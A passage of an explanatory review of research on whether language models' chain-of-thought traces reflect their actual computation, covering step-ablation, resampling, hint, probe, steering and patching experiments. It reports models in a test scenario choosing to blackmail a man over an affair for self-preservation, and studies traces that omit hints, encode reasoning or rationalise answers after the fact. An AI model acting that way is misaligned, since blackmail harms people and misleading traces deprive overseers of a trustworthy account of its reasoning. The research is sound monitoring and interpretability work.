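Traces from reasoning models can contain hundreds of sentences, so a test of the whole trace says little about any one of them. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the "mirage" experiments, measured the effect of individual steps. They changed the numbers in a step by small random amounts and then made the model answer immediately. They did this with the earlier steps intact, and again after changing the numbers in those too:

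N = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = (|N| + |S|) ÷ 2

Here "answer" means the one the model gives after the full, unedited trace.

The score includes S because redundant steps can hide one another's effect. Suppose a trace calculates 86 and then checks it by another method. If the experimenters alter only the check, the probability of 86 may stay at 95% because the original calculation is still there, so N is 0. If they alter the original calculation, the probability of 86 may be 60% with the check intact and 10% with the check altered too. S is then 0.5 and the score is 0.25, which reflects an effect of the check that N alone would miss.

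On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta Magazine reported this result as 30% to 60% of steps having "minimal causal impact". Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative". Most were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its work. A few steps had most of the effect. In a smaller model's traces for AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

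These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the score leaves out any effect on steps it would have written later. A calculation early in a long solution may not improve an immediate guess, even if everything after it builds on the result. The method also works by changing numbers, so it has little to change in a sentence such as "let's try induction".

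A pruning experiment gives more direct evidence. Accuracy stayed nearly the same when the team removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps.

The team then trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens on average. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is one third. This experiment is the most convincing of the three, because the model produced the shorter traces itself and could not benefit from steps that someone removed afterwards. It shows that, after a little training, the model could do without at least a third of the text.

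### Letting the model replace a step

An experiment captures a step's effect on later steps only if the model continues after the change. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for every sentence of 20 traces. They took the trace up to a given sentence and generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote something new there. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. They measured a sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

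The model was a version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters, trained on traces from R1. The team chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one successful and one failed trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

When the team forced an immediate answer after each sentence, as in truncation tests, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model continue, the most influential sentences were usually those in which it made a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which it abandoned an earlier approach.

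In one of the problems, for example, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began with the rule that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Suppose the next sentence proposes checking the answer by converting the number to decimal. That sentence contains no result, so a model forced to answer right after it would probably still give 20. If the model can continue, the check may lead it to 19. The conversion itself may seem unimportant under resampling, because once the text proposes it, the model will write much the same calculation every time.

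The study covered few problems, which the team chose because the outcome was uncertain. On a problem the model nearly always solves, a plan would have less opportunity to change the answer. Still, the contrast between the two measurements is a reason to be cautious about any figure for the share of steps that matter, since the same sentence can rank high or low depending on whether the model is allowed to continue.

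Resampling can also fail, because the model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They defined an idea's "resilience" as the number of attempts this took, and measured the idea's effect only in traces where it never appeared.

They applied this to four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can protect itself by blackmailing a man over an affair. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

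Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were probably justifications and that self-preservation may not have driven the blackmail. The conclusion about the statements is well supported, but the one about the motive is less so because the threat to the model was still in the prompt and could have influenced the choice without appearing in the trace.

### Edits the model would not have written

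The same study tested whether unnatural edits give misleading results. The team inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they sampled the model repeatedly at the chosen point and picked sentences it generated that expressed the same idea.

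Inserted sentences from outside the model typically had effects close to zero. Sentences the model had produced for that point in the text had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. Later passes receive only the text, so who wrote a sentence can't matter. The difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the preceding text.

The immediate reactions were more alike. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan within the next 128 characters after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of its own. The model seems to have often reacted to a handwritten sentence at first but later returned to its original plan.

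An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use its trace, because the edit may have been so out of place that the model treated it as an error. Truncation avoids inserting foreign text, which is one reason *LIFT* uses it, but it forces the model to answer in the middle of a trace, which is also unlike its normal behavior.

### Shuffled words

Written working normally has an order, since a calculation has to come after the results it uses. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) tested whether a model needs that order when it reads a finished trace. They had one model write the traces, shuffled them, and gave them to a second model or back to the first, which only had to produce the answer. They used eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

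The table gives the accuracy of one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on difficult MATH problems with open answers.

| Trace the model received | MMLU-Pro | Difficult MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original | 84.2% | 72.3% |

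Shuffling the sentences barely reduced the gain. When all the words were shuffled, the model kept 57% of the gain on the exam questions and 41% on the mathematics. Keeping groups of three neighbouring words together recovered much of the rest.

The model may have simply found the answer among the shuffled words. Wang and Wei tested this on multiple-choice questions by removing sentences in the traces that stated the answer, and accuracy stayed almost the same. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave practically no gain, so the subject's general vocabulary was not enough either.

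They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the words and short phrases in a trace, which they call "local co-occurrence activation". This resembles Kambhampati's idea that traces help a model retrieve answers. The explanation is plausible for exam questions, where a phrase such as "low serum sodium" may be enough for the model to pick the right option.

We learn much less about *procedure* from the experiment, because the shuffling came after the first model had done the work. A shuffled trace for 29 + 57 might begin "2 + 5 + 1 = 8" and end "9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1". A reader could still put the answer together, but only because the writer had worked out the carry before adding the tens. A shuffled mathematical trace also still contains the results of earlier steps, and often the final answer. To test whether order matters in producing a trace, an experimenter would have to disturb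 the trace while the model was still writing it.

### Copying the last number

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) centers on the difference between writing a trace and reading it. Liu studied three small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. On GSM8K, their final answer matched the last number in the trace at least 96% of the time. This is unsurprising when the trace ends by stating the answer, so Liu edited the traces to test whether anything else in them affected the final answer.

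The table gives accuracy on problems that each model had originally solved. The set of problems varies slightly from row to row.

| Trace the model received | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Wrong steps, correct answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
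| Original | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

Gemma scored low even with the original trace because it handled the test format poorly. For Qwen and Llama, the steps made practically no difference as long as the right answer was present.

In the rows with correct steps, Qwen could often complete the calculation when the answer was cut off, usually because only one operation remained. When a wrong number replaced the answer, Qwen almost never completed the calculation. It copied the wrong number 92% of the time, even though in many of those cases it could have worked out the right one from the same steps.

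The wording around a number, as well as its position, affects whether the models copy it. When Liu added a wrong number after the right answer in a phrase such as "actually it should be 85", Qwen copied it 77% of the time and Llama 85%. When the number appeared without any words, the rates fell to 45% and 26%. Qwen and Llama seem to copy the last number that the text presents as an answer. Gemma copied wrong numbers only 12% to 19% of the time in the cases where the test worked.

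Larger models also copied less. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied the wrong number 9.5% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model copied it about 5% to 32% of the time, depending on the number. Liu tested only these two models at that size. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was in between, at 71%. Frontier models may not copy in the same way.

Liu's experiments begin with a finished trace, and the model may have needed every step to arrive at the number it later copied, so copying does not show that the steps were useless. In that case, *dependence* and *content* both hold in the last stage, but only for that number, and the earlier steps had their effect while the model was writing the trace.

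This matters for any test that edits a finished trace. If the experimenter changes "carry 1" but leaves 86 at the end, a model that copies will answer 86, however important the carry was. The pruning experiment by Zhao and colleagues has this weakness, because the remaining steps may include the one that states the result. Lanham and colleagues avoided it in their planted-error test by having the model write a new continuation after the mistake.

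### Hints that the trace does not mention

In a hint experiment, the researcher changes the question and leaves the trace unedited. Lanham and colleagues credit the idea to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models solved examples that favoured a particular answer. The models tended to choose that answer, but their traces gave other reasons without mentioning the examples.

Reasoning models behave similarly. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints influenced the models, but the models often did not mention them in their traces.

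An experimenter has to compare answers with and without the hint, because the model might have chosen the suggested option anyway. Suppose it chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 50 of 100 runs with a hint suggesting B. About 20 of those 50 answers would probably have been B without the hint, so a trace from one of those runs can leave out the hint without omitting anything that affected the answer. The hint caused the other 30 or so, but we can't tell from a single trace whether its run was one of them.

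If a hint changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention the hint, *report* is false. *Dependence* may still be true, because the hint may have influenced the written steps, and those steps may then have led to the answer. Or the model may have taken its answer directly from the hint, without using the trace.

Macar and colleagues found evidence of this. They added sentences such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to questions for the 14-billion-parameter model they had used in *Thought Anchors*. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked one trace that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on, and generated 100 continuations each time.

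The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the wrong answer that the professor had suggested, even though the prompt no longer included the suggestion. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Part of this rise would probably occur with any trace that ended in that answer, including one written without a hint, so the experiment is better evidence that the answer depended on the trace than that the hint influenced the trace. Across all the traces, however, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the question contained a hint, which suggests that the hint did influence the writing and that the model reconsidered less.

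The team calls this "nudged reasoning". They describe a similar effect in hiring, where Qwen3-8B judged the same résumé under names typical of Black or white men or women. Traces in such tests almost never mention ethnicity or gender, but the name changed how often certain considerations came up. Some of these, such as being overqualified, strongly favoured rejection. A reader of one of these traces would see relevant reasons that affected the decision, but not why the model raised them for that candidate.

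Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more open about ordinary influences. Liu notes that Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) also observed unfaithful traces in more natural settings. One way to look for them is to ask a comparison question, then swap the two things compared. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In these wrong answers it sometimes argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, an objection it did not raise when the correct answer was no.

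Together, the two results suggest that the model leans towards answering "no", a bias that appears in neither trace. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, so someone who read only one wouldn't notice the problem. As with hints, the argument about continents may still have led the model to its answer in that run.

### Models trained to have a known defect

Nobody knows the right result of these tests for ordinary models, because nobody knows how the model reached its answer. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by training models to have a particular defect and checking whether the tests detected it. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples for each of three tasks, such as calculating dates. They chose tasks on which another small model scored below 20% without a trace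 and above 90% with one.

| Defect | How the team produced it | Test that should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation | The prompt gives the answer, and the model writes working for it anyway | *Necessity*: remove the trace |
| Encoded reasoning | A fixed code replaces numbers and key words in the trace | *Paraphrasability*: reword the trace |
| Internalised reasoning | The trace is about a different task, as in the swapped mazes | *Substantivity*: substitute an irrelevant trace of the same length |

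Each test compares the probability of the model's answer before and after the change. For necessity, the formula is

(log p − log q) ÷ −(log p + log q)

where p is the probability with the trace and q the probability without it. The result is close to 1 if removing the trace makes the answer very unlikely, and 0 if it makes no difference.

All three tests detected their intended defects, and the signal generally grew during training. The paraphrase signal was less stable, and on one task it weakened later in training. The models with encoded or internalised traces also had trouble staying accurate, so some of the change in signal may have come from the models getting worse at the task.

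The success with post-hoc rationalisation came in an easy case. When the team removed that model's trace, they left the correct answer in the prompt, so the model did not need the trace. A model that had settled on an answer by itself would be a harder and more realistic case.

The formula can also exaggerate small effects. If removing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. If it lowers the probability from 99.9% to 99%, the score is still 0.82, although the model would give the same answer almost every time. On easy questions, the score could therefore be high even when the trace hardly matters.

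The team judged each model by how far its scores had moved from those of the original OLMo model, which they assumed to be healthy. The tests are therefore most useful to a developer watching for defects during training, and less useful to an outsider who has only the finished model. A defect already in the original model would not show up as a change.

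## Measurements inside language models

When editing a trace doesn't change the model's answer, the text often can't show whether the model had that answer before the trace began. The model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token, might show this, because a model that already has an answer must hold it somewhere in them. Anyone can read and change the activations of a model whose parameters are public.

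### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations. A researcher can use one to test whether a model has worked out the carry in 29 + 57 before writing it. The researcher records the activations at the equals sign for thousands of sums, some with a carry and some without, and trains the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new sums, the activations contain information about the carry.

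*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses such information. A researcher runs the model on 29 + 57 and on 21 + 57, which needs no carry, and copies some activations from the second run into the first. If the answer to 29 + 57 changes from 86 to 76, the copied activations affected the carry.

*Steering* repeatedly adds the same list of numbers to the model's activations as it writes. The list might be the average difference between activations with and without a carry. If adding it makes the model carry where it shouldn't, the list influences carrying.

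Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* when they don't know in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few "features" out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as "a number ending in 6", and researchers can then remove the feature or copy it from one run to another.

A successful probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option, and trained a probe to recover that option from the activations at the end of the trace. For a Qwen model and a Gemma model, the probe was right more than 86% of the time in every setting, and it remained accurate when the model had rejected the hint. A probe that predicts a model's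 final answer may also be detecting information that does not affect the answer, unless an intervention shows otherwise.

### A leaning before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in a model's activations just before the trace begins. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The questions ask whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from a description, such as one of three books on a shelf. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the colon.

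Their probe is simple. From 500 questions, they computed

w = (mean activations before a "yes") − (mean activations before a "no")

and scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in the direction of w. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than a random question it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, were:

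| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answer best on tasks where the trace helped little or not at all. On logical deduction, where the trace helped most, the AUC for the other four models was only 0.69 to 0.78.

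On the anachronism questions, the probe must have detected more than whether a sentence contained an anachronism. The model got about 12% of these questions wrong, so a probe that only recognised real anachronisms would have had an AUC of about 0.88. The actual probe also predicted most of the model's mistakes, which suggests that it detected which answer the model was likely to give.

To test whether this direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped more answers than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. The random vectors also flipped some answers, but the share generally levelled off at around 50%, as expected from a damaged model guessing between two options.

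Steering also changed the traces. A model pushed towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him seem plausible. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues emphasise these two patterns, a false premise that supports the new answer and a true premise that the answer contradicts. But in a random sample of 200 such traces, which a language model had classified, 108 had both faults, 47 had only false premises, and 40 had only a conclusion that didn't follow. Much of the steered text was therefore incoherent, and only a minority looks like a skilful defence of a chosen answer.

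The steering also continued up to the final answer, so, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, it may have pushed the model towards "yes" at that point regardless of the trace. Their experiment shows that the direction can change an answer, but not how much an unsteered model relies on it before the trace.

These models had usually formed an answer before writing, but text could still overturn it. Replacing the trace with one that implied the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of the models' answers on anachronisms, the task on which the probe was nearly perfect. Without a contradicting trace, the models kept at least 86% of their answers.

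In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering along w flipped hardly any answers. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained by reinforcement learning work out more of the answer in the trace. They also mention that this method of steering may be too weak to control such models.

### Easy questions and hard questions

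Larger reasoning models also seem to have an answer early on some questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux contains exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that often require several steps.

The team tried to predict the model's eventual answer at successive points in each trace in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations, cut off the trace and made the model answer, and used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the text so far indicated an answer. If the probe and the forced answer match the eventual answer long before Gemini detects an answer in the text, the model could already answer the question while the trace still presented it as open.

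This happened often on MMLU. The probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, and Gemini reached their accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The team compared how steeply the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the average difference between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much smaller in that model.

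One MMLU question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in R1's eventual answer was above 90% before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that level.

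How hard a question is can depend on the model. When Boppana and colleagues applied their probes to smaller models trained on R1's traces, the answers became readable later in the trace. For the smallest (1.5 billion parameters), the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the team works, reports in its summary of the study, *Reasoning Theater*, that probes using one token's activations at a time got at most 32% of answers right, barely better than guessing. The successful probes combined the activations of all tokens so far and averaged 88% on MMLU. A more powerful probe might itself combine facts that the model has not yet combined. This is unlikely to fully explain the probes' success, because the forced answers followed a similar pattern without a probe.

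The study calls text "performative" if the model writes it after its answer becomes readable. Goodfire says the word does not imply deception. It doesn't imply that the text is useless either. When the team stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and lost about 3% of the accuracy. On GPQA, they saved 33% of the tokens and lost no accuracy. The loss on MMLU may mean that the remaining text would have corrected some answers, or that the probe misread some. Either way, most of the text they cut had little effect on the result. Goodfire also points out that a model trained only for accuracy may benefit from writing more when it is already confident, since a small chance of error remains.

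### Predicting whether a hint will work

Mirtaheri and Belkin studied post-hoc rationalisation in a setting where they knew what had changed the answer. They gave questions to Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag that marked one option as correct.

They call a run "motivated" if the model switches to the suggested option, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the suggested option anyway. They excluded traces that mentioned the hint and then trained probes to identify the motivated runs.

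Before the trace began, a probe could predict whether the model would switch. It did so about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the complete trace. At the end of the trace, the probe was better than GPT-5 nano at separating motivated runs from aligned ones. The activations therefore contained evidence about the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano could not find in the text, though a stronger reader might find more of it.

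The probe could predict the switch even if the model had not yet made it. A model that is unsure about a question is probably easier to sway, so the probe may partly detect uncertainty. The hints did work more often on commonsense questions than on algebra problems, where the model could calculate the answer itself. A hint may also take effect through the trace, as in the "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues described.

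Mirtaheri and Belkin also probed for the hint throughout the trace. The probe could recover the suggested option at the start, did little better than chance in the middle, and could recover it again near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. This is plausible, but the hint was still available in the middle of the trace, because attention could reach it in the question from any later token. Patching the activations near the end would test more directly whether the model used the hint there.

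### Arithmetic computed along the way

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in arithmetic. A typical problem reads "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt gives the model three solved examples. The model then writes out the equations, finds that B = 5, substitutes this into the first equation and answers 6. All values are single digits, and the models solve almost every problem.

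The team trained a separate probe for each variable at every layer and position. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no sum appearing in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5. They counted a value as computed once a probe could read it correctly more than 90% of the time.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace read B correctly in 50.5% of problems and A in only 17.9%. During the trace, these figures rose to 100% and 97.4%, and each value became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters all passed 90% only during the trace. Some computation seems to happen while the model reads the question, since B was already readable in about half of the problems, and in 67% for a 32-billion-parameter model. But none of the models had reliably computed even the first sum by then.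 When a problem included an equation that the answer did not need, the value from that equation never became reliably readable.

Patching showed that the models used the values they wrote in their traces. The team copied in activations from a problem with different numbers but left the text of the trace unchanged. Patching the relevant part of the trace often made the model give the other problem's answer, while patching the question had little effect. The activations that mattered were in the equation the model was completing or in the last place where the trace stated a value the model needed. For example, the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the earlier statement that B = 5. The written carry in an addition is supposed to work this way, and the result confirms *dependence* and *content* for these problems.

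Kudo and colleagues conclude that the trace is faithful. The probes give some support to that stronger claim, because the values inside the network matched the steps in both content and order. The patching experiment provides less evidence about it, because the team kept the written trace fixed, so changes to the question could not affect the answer through the text. They acknowledge that they tested how the answer depends on the trace, but not how the trace depends on what the model computed before it.

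In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found both calculation and rationalisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder to trace which parts of the network contributed to each number the model wrote. The model calculated the value it gave for an easy square root. It could not work out the cosine of a large number, and the trace showed no sign that it had calculated the value it wrote. When the user suggested a final answer to a similar cosine problem, the model worked backwards from that answer. The problem asked for five times the cosine and the user suggested 4, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine.

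A reader could not tell from the form of these traces which value the model had really computed. In the last case, the model even reasoned in the opposite direction from the one the trace stated, so *report* was false. These are individual examples that the researchers chose because they could follow them, and we can't infer from them how often the model does each of these things.

### How both patterns can occur

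The two sets of results are compatible if traces can work in different ways. A model can recognise in one pass that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, because it only needs to connect a couple of familiar facts. To find A in the arithmetic problem, it needs the result of one sum before it can do the next. Kudo and colleagues make this argument, and point out that the early probes of Cox and colleagues also performed poorly on logical deduction, the task most like arithmetic. The same explanation fits the difference between MMLU and GPQA in R1, and Lanham and colleagues' finding that cutting off a trace mattered far more in algebra than in school science.

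Difficulty does not fully explain which computations a model leaves for the trace. Two single-digit sums should fit easily within the layers of a model with billions of parameters, yet the models in the arithmetic study did not finish them before writing. This may be partly because the solved examples showed that the model would first copy out the equations, so it did not need the answer at the start. A model may therefore put off work that it could have done before writing.

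An early answer and real computation can also occur in the same trace. On the sports questions, the probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers with an AUC of 0.956. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis in 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, the model changed 52% of its answers. It often still needed the trace to reach the answer that its early activations predicted, so a readable early answer doesn't prove that the text after it is a rationalisation.

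### Does "aha" coincide with a change?

Adding text to the context can change a model's internal state, because every activation depends on the text so far. When the trace grows by a sentence, the network computes new activations, and a probe can read a quite different answer from them. Kambhampati and colleagues object to R1-Zero's "aha moment" on the grounds that the word only adds to the context, but this does not rule out a change in internal state.

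Boppana and colleagues give an example of such a change, from a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 at first leaned towards an option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90% as the trace went through the choices. At step 38, the trace turned to the differences between the two versions, and the probe's prediction shifted sharply to another option. The realisation appeared in the text at about the same time as the decoded answer changed.

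The team had Gemini label the steps in which R1 reconsidered, had a realisation or abandoned an approach. On MMLU, these made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They were therefore only about twice as common when confidence was lower, whereas the study's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large changes in the decoded answer.

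The timing of these reconsiderations was inconsistent. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20% in the probability of the leading answer, then checked the next ten steps for reconsiderations. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change as at other times, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the phrases tended to come before the change. Different thresholds and window lengths changed the results substantially, and the team concludes that there is no simple rule. A "wait" is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer is unsettled, and it doesn't reliably mark the point where the answer changes.

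*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether these turns improve the answer. It uses over a million traces from Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, collected while the models were being trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged that the model switched strategy partway through in about 6% of the traces. The smallest model answered correctly in 2.6% of traces with a switch and 16.4% of those without one.

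That comparison makes switching look worse than it is. More than four fifths of the switches occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it switched. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. After adjusting for differences between problems, switching was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. On crossword clues, traces with a switch did better, though the difference was not statistically significant. A model is also more likely to change its approach when an attempt is going badly, so the switch may not have caused the failure. The study looked only at text, so it can't show whether anything changed in the activations.

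In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model attempt each problem again after a sentence telling it to wait and reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32% to 41%, with about twice as many answers changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong. So inserting these words can lead to a better answer, even though the model's own changes of direction usually accompanied failure. The main comparison had no second attempt with a neutral sentence, which would have shown how much the wording mattered.

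An apparent "aha" may introduce useful information without affecting the model's answer. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the arrangement of letters stand for words. The models often reached a better interpretation during an apparent "aha" but failed to adopt it. They also detected conflicts without revising effectively, and further tests suggested that the text already in the trace may have held them back.

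### What the tools can miss

Most of this evidence comes from small models or simple tasks. Cox and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, and Kudo and colleagues used sums with one-digit results. Boppana and colleagues studied much larger models but still used multiple-choice questions, because their probe needs a short, fixed list of possible answers, which a mathematical proof doesn't have. Outside researchers also can't measure the activations of closed frontier models.

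Results can change with model size even within one family. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two Pythia models as they worked on GSM8K problems. They copied features from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one. This significantly raised the probability of the correct answer in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. With only two sizes, it is hard to say where the change occurs or whether it continues in larger models. Chen and colleagues also found that the useful information was spread over many features, which makes it harder to explain an answer by pointing to a few of them.

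A model may activate the same sparse autoencoder features when it answers directly and when it answers after a trace. This overlap does not by itself show that the features influence the answer, or that the trace reflects the answer's real basis. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shared features influence the answer, using five models and four sets of questions. They measured how much the active features overlapped at the point of answering, then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

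Overlap was generally high, but it barely predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for an unrelated measure. The shared features did matter as a group, because removing them lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other features.

Wang and colleagues treat a large effect as evidence of a faithful trace, which seems too generous. Suppose a model settles on option B immediately and then writes a trace to justify it. The features that represent B would be active both with and without the trace, and removing them would make B less likely. The test would therefore give a high score to post-hoc rationalisation, which it is meant to rule out.

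### When a test changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) raise the most general objection to these tools in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They argue that an intervention can make a model stop using the steps that the researcher wants to test. They gave GPT-OSS-20B additions such as 111 + 435, which it solved by adding 400, then 30, then 5. They then put 256 of the model's reasoning traces into a standard format and changed one digit in the numbers that a step depended on.

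On average, the model's next result followed the altered number only 39% of the time. Even when the model just had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original answer about half the time. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that, in those cases, the model had determined the answer independently of the trace. But the trace still contained "541 + 5", so the model could have recomputed 546 from it in one pass. The model would then still be using the trace, though not in the way they were testing for.

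When the model could continue freely after the change, it usually pointed out the error and corrected it. It did so in 73% of the 60 continuations that the team classified by hand. In another 23%, it reached the right answer without acknowledging the error, sometimes by adding an odd extra step. For example, after an error turned "252 + 100" into "252 + 500", the model subtracted 325 to get 427. The trace looks like a calculation, but the model must have had 427, or some way of obtaining it, before choosing 325.

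The team then made the same change inside the network, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when the change was in the middle layers, roughly the 5th to the 19th, and mostly kept its original result when the change was earlier or later. Kang and colleagues propose that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then draws on other parts of the text, whereas a change in the middle layers comes too late to be detected but early enough to affect the result. They also found that forcing the model to use attention patterns from undisturbed runs could change which route it took to the answer.

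This explanation is plausible, though the layer results alone don't prove it. Late changes may fail because attention has already copied the number elsewhere. Early changes leave more layers in which other evidence in the trace can outweigh the altered digit, even if the model has no mechanism for detecting errors. The experiments also cover a narrow task, which the model may be able to solve in a single pass without any steps.

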